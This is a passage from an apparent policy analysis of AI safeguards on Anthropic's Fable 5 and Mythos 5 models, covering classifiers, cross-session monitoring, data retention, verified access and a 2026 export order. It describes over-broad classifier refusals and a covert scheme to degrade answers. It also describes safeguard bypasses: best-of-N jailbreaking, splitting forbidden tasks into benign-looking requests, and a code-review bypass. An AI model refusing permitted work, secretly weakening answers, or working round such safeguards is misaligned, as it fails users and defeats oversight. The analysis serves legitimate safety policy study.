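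Fallback still has drawbacks, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes. The app tells the user about the switch, then stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. For some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a request even when it blocks the request before any output. Anthropic says this disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Developers using Fable through Anthropic's API get a plain block unless they set up fallback themselves. This default is a smaller burden than a compulsory refusal because developers can set up fallback, but it is hard to see what protection the default adds.

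*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch from Fable to Opus in a separate log and not in the answer. Independent evaluators who wanted to know how good Fable was had to search the logs for the tasks that Opus had done.

Partial answers are harder to assess because much depends on what the model leaves out. In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro partially answered 64.3% of dual-use prompts, and the researchers singled out nine of 18 leading models for giving partial answers often. These answers could range from a harmless overview to a complete protocol with a disclaimer, and Weidener and colleagues have not yet examined which kind was more common. Deniz and colleagues found the second kind in one of Google's Gemma models, which added an ethical preface and then supplied the harmful content in full.

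Whether a warning is enough depends on the threat model. A warning may work as well as a refusal for someone about to mix two cleaning products by accident. But it does nothing to stop a poisoner, so it would fail even the suitability step if the aim were to stop deliberate attacks.

Later review is the least restrictive response for the user, but the provider can't take an answer back. It suits harms that take many requests, such as a hacking campaign, because the provider may notice the pattern and close the account in time. It is a poor substitute for refusal when one answer could be enough to cause the harm. It also reduces users' privacy because it requires monitoring.

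### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised software, although nobody had trained it for the task.

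Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, describes stronger evidence. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed all the pairs with one. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The threat was plausible enough to justify a strong safeguard, but it didn't by itself justify blocking questions about blood tests.

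Customers complained at once that harmless questions were being refused, as reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across all users, including programmers and novelists, so the share must have been far higher for someone who asked mainly about biology.

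In early August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the first version had deliberately blocked "almost all biology queries". Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, spelling out harmless uses. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so professional researchers could not rely on Fable. Anthropic's remedy for them was verified access, which a later section covers.

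### Was the first version necessary?

Anthropic defends the broad block by comparing it with delaying the model's release until the classifier was better, which it says would have taken "weeks or months". Delay would have been more restrictive. A nurse with a question about a blood test would have had only a weaker model either way, but delay would have made programmers and most other users wait for Fable too. Delay would have been at least as safe, because nobody can misuse a model that isn't available, but it doesn't count against the broad block because it is the more restrictive option.

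A narrower classifier on launch day would have been less restrictive. Anthropic could say that it didn't have one, although it had been working on safeguards for this class of model for months before the launch, and the August rewrite took several weeks. It was also easy to foresee that people would ask a chatbot about their symptoms. But attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so each exemption needs testing, and users' complaints may have shown Anthropic which exemptions mattered most.

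Anthropic set the deadline itself. It wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. That doesn't show that money decided the date, but a lack of time is a weaker excuse when the developer chose the timetable and stands to gain from it.

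Comparing the two versions' miss rates would settle most of this, but the August announcement doesn't include them. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. If the new version misses no more than the old one, then most of the earlier fallbacks added no protection, and the first version was unnecessary once Anthropic could have had the second ready. If the new version misses more, Anthropic gave up some protection to reduce the burden, and should say how much. An outside evaluator could compare the two confidentially.

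On present evidence, the broad block was a reasonable emergency measure, but Anthropic has not shown that it was necessary. Fallback kept the burden fairly low, and the company narrowed the block within two months. But at launch it set no review date and said only that it hoped to narrow the safeguards "as soon as possible", which users had no way to enforce.

False positive rates can also understate the burden. By September, Anthropic described biology as one of the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but still advised professional biologists not to use Fable for their research. The two statements are consistent if a blocked toxicologist doesn't count as a false positive, because Anthropic means to block toxicology. Under a least-restrictive-means test, however, a blocked toxicologist with a legitimate question bears a burden whether the classifier erred or worked as intended.

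### The safety margin and the four cyber categories

Anthropic explains its broad blocking with the idea of a safety margin. If all requests were ranked from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, a classifier with no margin would start blocking where the risky requests begin. Anthropic sets the boundary closer to the harmless end, so the classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless. Disguised or unusual dangerous requests are then less likely to get through.

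For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides the line into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
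| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, investigating a break-in | Allow, apart from errors within the margin |

The categories are useful because they separate restrictions with different burdens and justifications. Ransomware is far more useful to attackers than to defenders, so blocking it places little burden on honest users. Breaking into a client's network with permission is ordinary professional work, and Anthropic accepts that only the context separates it from a crime. Blocking that work is necessary only as long as Anthropic can't check who is asking and whether they have permission.

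The classifiers' safety margin is the hardest part to defend under a strict test, because it blocks requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow. It is suitable only if some dangerous requests fall inside it. Evaluating a wider margin would mean comparing the share of attacks it stops that would otherwise succeed with the number of harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If that increase stopped no attacks in testing, a smaller margin would have been equally effective and less restrictive.

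Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign. If Lee's experience was typical, the classifier was reacting more to the subject of cybersecurity than to the danger of the request.

Anthropic narrowed these safeguards in September with Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports a 60% fall in false positives for cybersecurity. Part of the fall came from a policy change that lets the new model look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 specifies that users may search for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, the finished form that an outsider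 would see. Allowing more kinds of requests can reduce blocking without making the classifier more accurate, so the 60% fall doesn't measure better classification alone.

The evidence on protection is much better here than for biology. The Fable 5.1 classifiers work in two stages. A quick check on the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and a separate AI model examines whatever the first check flags. In Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, this system scored at the top of the scale. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 for an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model and return to an earlier point whenever a classifier blocked it. The new system also blocked much less defensive coding.

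Outside testers spent about 74 hours attacking the new safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. They didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of these, they had split a forbidden task into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational. Every exemption gives an attacker more permitted requests to combine. Blocking all of these requests would also stop defenders from making them, so looking for suspicious combinations may be the less restrictive remedy, if the provider keeps enough records to detect them.

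These results suggest that at least part of the original cyber block was unnecessary by September. They are weaker evidence about June, when the improved classifiers may not have existed and fewer public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and the new classifiers remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

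### Hidden and visible safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard on work to build the most advanced AI models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model on many computers at once. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user, rather than fall back to another model. It could do this by, for instance, altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

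Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company thought a rule alone would not stop those most willing to break it.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", according to Goldman. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI questioned whether the policy would make anyone safer. He argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the technology would keep advancing while the gap between Anthropic and everyone else grew.

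Howard's objection concerns suitability. A limit that exempts the leading company may do little to slow AI development as a whole. If the aim is instead to keep the most powerful systems with careful developers, the limit might work, but Anthropic is then judging its own competitors. A developer that profits from a restriction should have to give better evidence for it than one that only loses customers because of it.

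Hiding the safeguard fails the necessity test. Secrecy does make it harder for people to learn how to avoid a classifier, because they can't tell when they have triggered it. But Anthropic openly told users when they had triggered the biology and cyber classifiers, which guard against more direct and possibly deadly misuse. It is difficult to explain why secrecy was essential for chip design if it wasn't needed for biological weapons. Arkansas had the same difficulty justifying its ban on half-inch beards when it allowed much longer hair.

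The hidden version was also far more burdensome for each person it affected. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days on a design that doesn't work, with no reason to suspect the tool. Other users have to wonder whether each poor answer was weakened on purpose. A hidden safeguard also produces no complaints that could be used to estimate its false positive rate, so neither the public nor the developer would learn how many harmless projects it had damaged.

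Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. The revised system card of 11 June says that these requests now fall back to an Opus model, with a notice to users in Anthropic's apps, as biology and cybersecurity requests do. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. However, users can now count and report them.

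## Monitoring and data retention

Splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests, as the testers of Fable 5.1 did, works best against a safety system that judges each request separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a system administrator might ask either question, but the two together may be preparation for a break-in.

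Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until the model complies. Someone who steals a company's access key can send requests that each look ordinary, so that only a change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also go wrong gradually. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

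To catch such patterns, a provider has to compare requests across sessions and accounts, so someone has to keep a record. That record is a burden even if nobody misuses it, because hackers could steal it or a court could demand it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the judge made the company keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their conversations.

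### How much to keep

The size of the burden depends on what the provider stores, for how long, who holds the encryption keys, whether people read the data and what signal leaves the customer's system. A provider has several options for what to store:

- Classifier results only: even under older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An account with hundreds of blocked requests in an hour would stand out, so these results may be enough to catch best-of-N jailbreaking.
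- Flagged content: Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. For most OpenAI models there, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. An investigator can then read the suspicious requests, but not the ones that looked harmless.
- All content: this is the only option of the three that would reliably catch Houze's example, because neither conversation need trigger a classifier.

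Stopping best-of-N jailbreaking does not require keeping every conversation. Keeping them all can be justified only by the need to stop slower and better disguised attacks.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic chose to keep everything. On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days of retention for that model and for Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners can use. Consumers saw no change, since Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected businesses that had zero data retention, and it worked like this:

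1. Anthropic, or in some cases a cloud company, stores all prompts and responses for 30 days.
2. Automated systems search them for signs of misuse.
3. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it. A log that reviewers can't alter records each access.
4. The system deletes the data after 30 days, unless the automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged content can stay for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

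Some of the strongest objections came from Bedrock customers. Model providers had never before seen what these customers typed, but InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that, for the new models, prompts and answers had to leave AWS and go to Anthropic. A bank or hospital would have to amend contracts, update its list of companies that handle its data and check that it still had a legal basis for each use. American law requires an agreement for sharing patient data, which some healthcare customers had with AWS but not with Anthropic. Europeans worried that American authorities could demand the data from an American company.

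Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, also objected to the timing in Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, calling it "a major disservice to customers" to rush out the models and the retention rule together. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

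In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic defended the rule as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow. Calling the rule essential is a claim that it is necessary, and within a week a competitor had proposed an alternative.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

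On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system that it said could find patterns across conversations without giving its staff access to them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
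2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and may choose to share some of them if it appeals.

The one standing exception to the promise is for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images and has people review them because American law requires it to report such material.

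The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the system's early testers. OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By November OpenAI had added the system to its developer documentation, which cites the white paper.

The documentation also describes two exceptions to zero data retention, both of which require written notice to the customer. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI can require specific customers to let it store encrypted logs on its servers, though its staff don't read them unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm.

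### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

One day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was softening its rule. Anthropic must already have been working on the change, because it says it developed the new system, announced on 1 September, with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that businesses generally accepted the case for monitoring. They objected to Anthropic holding the data and to its staff reading it, because many of these businesses work under strict rules about who may see legal files or drug-safety reports.

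With all its options switched on, the system works as follows:

1. The customer stores the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Automated systems scan a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen passwords.
3. The systems send any flag to the customer. Pogorelec reports that these alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses.
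4. The customer's own staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations.

Anthropic released the system as a public beta in November. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft's equivalent service was planned but not yet available.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
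|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| For how long | 30 days, or longer if flagged | The August preview gives no period | 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer chooses to | The customer | The customer |
| Who can read flagged conversations | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
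| What the developer's staff learn | The flagged content | Its category and severity | The September announcement mentions no signal to them |

The newer designs move some of the burden to the customer. A law firm that had zero data retention before June could use Claude without anyone keeping a log. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it has to keep a log, protect it, pay for the storage and have someone answer the alerts. It also loses some features, such as submitting large batches of requests for later processing, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia similarly said of OpenAI's system that zero data retention only changes who does the investigating. Most regulated businesses would probably still prefer this arrangement, because their security teams already do such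 work and have clearance to see the data.

### Was the 30-day rule necessary?

Neither company had a finished alternative in June, and an unfinished design can't show that an existing one is unnecessary. But at least two less restrictive options needed little new technology.

One less restrictive option was to leave the data with the cloud company. AWS now stores the Fable traffic on Bedrock, doesn't share it with Anthropic, and has its own staff review what the classifiers flag. It keeps the same data for the same period as before, so the protection should be similar. A bank that already trusts AWS no longer has to trust anyone else. The change could reduce protection somewhat if AWS's reviewers know less about attacks on Claude than Anthropic's do, or if an attacker splits the work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service.

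The other option was to exempt low-risk customers. Anthropic did this in September, when it let eligible businesses use Fable with zero data retention until the new system was ready. On Bedrock this arrangement runs until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits it to a business's own internal applications and lets Anthropic withdraw it in response to misuse. Some customers could therefore use the model for up to four months without the retention that Anthropic had called essential in August.

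This exemption is the best evidence that the June rule was too broad. Granting an exemption mainly requires deciding whom to trust, and by June Anthropic already knew many of its large customers well. Anthropic could answer that reputable companies also have their passwords stolen, and that it needed a few months of experience with the model to judge the risk. It may also have accepted weaker protection in September to keep customers. If so, the exemption shows only that Anthropic no longer thought the rule was worth losing customers over, and the rule may still have been necessary.

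Anthropic also has not justified a 30-day retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company says it must store data "for a meaningful period of time" but doesn't argue for that length. A patient attacker can wait out any retention period, so the value of a longer one depends on how many more attacks the last weeks of data help detect. Anthropic could measure this by running its software on only the first seven or 14 days of each campaign it has detected since June. If the software would have caught nearly all of them, the longer period adds little except a larger store of private conversations.

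### Do the lighter designs detect as much?

Anthropic calls its new safeguards "state-of-the-art", and OpenAI says its system strengthens protection. Neither announcement includes a detection rate, a false positive rate or a comparison with the 30-day rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written soon after both announcements, adds that neither company had published an independent audit.

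There is some reason to expect similar detection wherever the customer keeps the conversations, since the same software scanning the same 30 days of them should raise the same flags. The difference is in how people review those flags. Anthropic says that a person who looks at a flag "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". Its own reviewers can recognise a method they have seen in another company's account, but a hospital's security team sees only the hospital's alerts. An alert that doesn't include the conversation also takes longer to check, because the team has to find the relevant records first.

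Comparing the designs would not be very difficult. Testers could stage attack campaigns in ordinary business accounts, each spread over several sessions, and run the same campaigns under the 30-day rule and under the new systems. By the earlier calculation, 29 campaigns without a miss would rule out a miss rate of 10% or more. The testers should also record how many campaigns someone stopped and how quickly, since flags offer no protection if nobody reads them.

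Customers also need a way to check that the monitoring is as private as the companies promise. The software has to decrypt conversations to scan them, so the company's systems have access even if its staff don't. Confidential computing could help by handling the data in a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. A related technique, remote attestation, lets the hardware prove which program is running there. A customer could then release its keys only to a version of the monitoring software that an outside auditor had found to send out nothing but a category and a severity.

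OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a team working on such technology, argues in a talk abstract, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that these methods offer stronger guarantees than policy alone. He also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, appeals and what to do after an incident. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the provider must update the software often, and each new version needs another audit. If the audit takes a month, customers must either run outdated monitoring or trust a program that nobody outside the company has examined.

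### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its access key or if an agent has broken into an internal database. But criminals can register a company and buy access in its name. They would then learn from an alert that they had been detected, and perhaps which activity triggered it.

Anthropic reduces this risk by deciding which organisations are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still check each request. But its September announcement doesn't explain how the company would learn that a customer was ignoring alerts about its own conduct. Anthropic could require the system to send it each alert's category and severity too, as OpenAI's does. That would reveal much less than sharing the conversation, so it would close a large gap in monitoring with little extra burden.

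A label for hacking activity might describe a criminal or a security firm testing a client's network with permission, and OpenAI can't read the conversations to find out which. An honest customer can share them to show that its work is legitimate, but it then gives up the privacy it was promised. A dishonest customer can refuse or share only the harmless parts. OpenAI therefore has to choose between suspending an account based on a label and leaving a possible attacker online.

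Safety Retention also lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from the suspicious customer, keep what its classifiers flag and have staff read it. In principle, this is much less restrictive than storing every customer's conversations in case one of them is dangerous. Its weakness is that the written notice gives an attacker time to leave, while the earlier conversations remain in the attacker's own storage. The customer's agreement could partly address this by requiring the customer to preserve those records after receiving a notice, and by letting OpenAI suspend access until the customer confirms that it has done so.

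Attackers can also divide their work among several customers' accounts, and both companies mention coordination across accounts as a reason for monitoring. But when each customer keeps its own logs, the software may never process two customers' conversations together, and neither company explains in its announcement whether the software can compare them.

### Businesses, consumers and data protection law

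The lighter designs are available only to some businesses. OpenAI has to approve a customer for zero data retention, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security calls this feedback from "a self-selected group of large buyers". People with consumer accounts at either company, including paid ones, get neither system.

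Large customers could threaten to take their business elsewhere, and OpenAI's preview made the threat more credible. A person who asks a chatbot about a medical condition or a divorce may reveal something as sensitive as a bank's files, but has no comparable influence. Under a least-restrictive-means test, the burden on that person would count whether or not anyone negotiated over it.

European data protection law already goes some way towards this. The Next Web notes that retention by the provider is awkward to approve under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. When a business uses Claude through the API, Anthropic describes itself as the data processor, handling personal data on the customer's behalf. The customer then normally has to justify the processing, and if it relies on its legitimate interests, it has to meet the necessity test from the ruling on railway passengers' titles.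 A European bank that qualifies for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has a less intrusive option, so leaving 30 days of its clients' data with Anthropic would be harder to defend. The bank would need to know how well each design detects misuse, which is another reason for Anthropic to publish the figures.

The developer of a consumer chatbot usually decides why and how to use the data, so the developer has to justify storing it. It has two good arguments for treating consumers differently from business customers. First, it has to store old conversations anyway, because people expect to find them when they come back. Second, a company can send alerts about an employee to its security team, but a consumer who misuses a chatbot would receive the alert themselves, so someone who works for the developer may have to read flagged conversations.

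Neither argument justifies letting staff read conversations that no system has flagged, or keeping deleted ones longer than the monitoring requires. OpenAI's Private Retention shows that a developer can hold encrypted logs on its own servers and scan them automatically without routine human review. A consumer version would need an exception for flagged conversations, but the user wouldn't have to rent cloud storage or manage keys. The log of every time a reviewer opens a conversation would work the same way for a consumer account as for a bank's.

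## Deciding who may use a dangerous capability

When Claude Fable 5 refuses a question about toxins, it refuses toxicologists as well as poisoners, because the classifier responds to the request and has almost no information about the person asking. Under tiered access, the public gets a version of the model with strong safeguards, and people whose identity and work the developer has verified get a version with fewer.

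Anthropic does this with a single model, which it released on 9 June 2026 as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two versions differ only in their safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives an example of what the safeguards hold back. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. That speed could help a security team learn which flaws to fix first, but it could also let a criminal attack before the team has finished.

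Tiered access burdens nobody more than blocking everyone does. The public has the safeguarded version either way, and verified users gain access to the capability. A total block therefore fails the necessity step unless admitting verified users adds risk.

Each additional verified user adds some risk, because the user may turn out to be malicious or may lose a password to someone who is. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check of his credentials. Suppose, for illustration, that each verified biologist has a one in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of the account. With 100 biologists, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 0.1%. With 10,000, it is nearly 10%. A developer might therefore reasonably start with a small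 group when a single misuse could be catastrophic, but the same caution would be excessive for phishing emails.

The developer can also reduce the added risk by unlocking only the subject a user needs. A virologist doesn't need help breaking into networks, so Anthropic's biology programme relaxes the biology safeguards and leaves the others in place.

Another option is to give people the results of a capability without open-ended use of it. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Anthropic opened Mythos-powered scans to customers on its Enterprise plans. For a business that only wants to repair its own software, the scans may be nearly as useful as Mythos. But an attacker could submit someone else's code, so the tool still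 needs some check on who is using it and on whose code.

### Who gets in

At first, Anthropic chose its own partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the programme began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology, security and financial firms. By June, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

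People can now apply for access through two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for security teams doing defensive work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the models the program covers, from Sonnet 5.5 to Mythos 5.2. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards suited to professional research. Anthropic developed the life sciences program's access to Mythos with the U.S. government and had enrolled the first participants by September, when it released Mythos 5.1.

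OpenAI also has a programme for each field. Trusted Access for Cyber covers security work, and according to Axios the company gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Liu, a blogger who had enrolled in it, reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that he found Anthropic's cyber programme similar when he applied. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI", so a capable laboratory without such an agreement does not qualify, however good its safety record.

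The companies say more about who may apply than about what applicants must disclose. OpenAI considers a life-science institution's governance and its biosafety and security controls, so an applicant should expect to describe how it runs its laboratories. Anthropic's Mythos customers must accept 30 days of data retention by default. Security customers who already have zero data retention may be able to keep it until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available to them, but the Mythos page mentions no such arrangement for life scientists. A biologist may therefore have to reveal an unpublished drug project both in the application and in stored prompts.

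Foreign organisations have found it harder to get access than American ones. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of U.S. organisations, although Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it was working with the government to admit others. People who work alone may also struggle to get access. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as open to vetted "individuals and organizations". On its page for Mythos 5.2, it says that life-science researchers can apply, but that it currently gives access to "a set of vetted organizations".

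Neither company appears to publish current figures for how many applicants it admits, how many it refuses or how many win an appeal. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate the share of honest applicants a programme turns away, which is its false positive rate. That rate also affects the case for the public safeguards, because Anthropic says professional biologists whom Fable blocks can seek verified access. If 2,000 laboratories could use the model safely and the programme admits 20, most of them remain fully blocked.

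### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted access to them by nationality. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

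The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they too needed ways to check users' nationality.

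The government's public explanation was brief. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Reuters obtained the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic complained the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

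The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts differ on how much this mattered. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes a warning that the method gave access to Fable's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said on 12 June that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and then ran the same tasks on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

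If those results are right, keeping Chinese intelligence officers away from what Amazon had found achieved nothing, because a Chinese model could already do it. But the results don't show how much the method could do. Amazon's researchers may have tried it on easy code, where a weak model does as well as a strong one. A better test would use the method on difficult code and check whether Fable finds flaws that Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account describes no such test.

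The public knows Amazon's account mainly through Anthropic, and Commerce has said little more. The Miami Herald reported that when the restrictions ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He didn't say whether the method had been dangerous. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That would weaken the case for the order, but it is Anthropic's account of the government testers' opinion.

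The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's also regained access. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. On 30 June the government told Anthropic in a further letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

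By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### What else the government could have done

Take the aim to be keeping Fable's most dangerous hacking abilities from foreign military intelligence. At least six alternatives were worth considering on 12 June:

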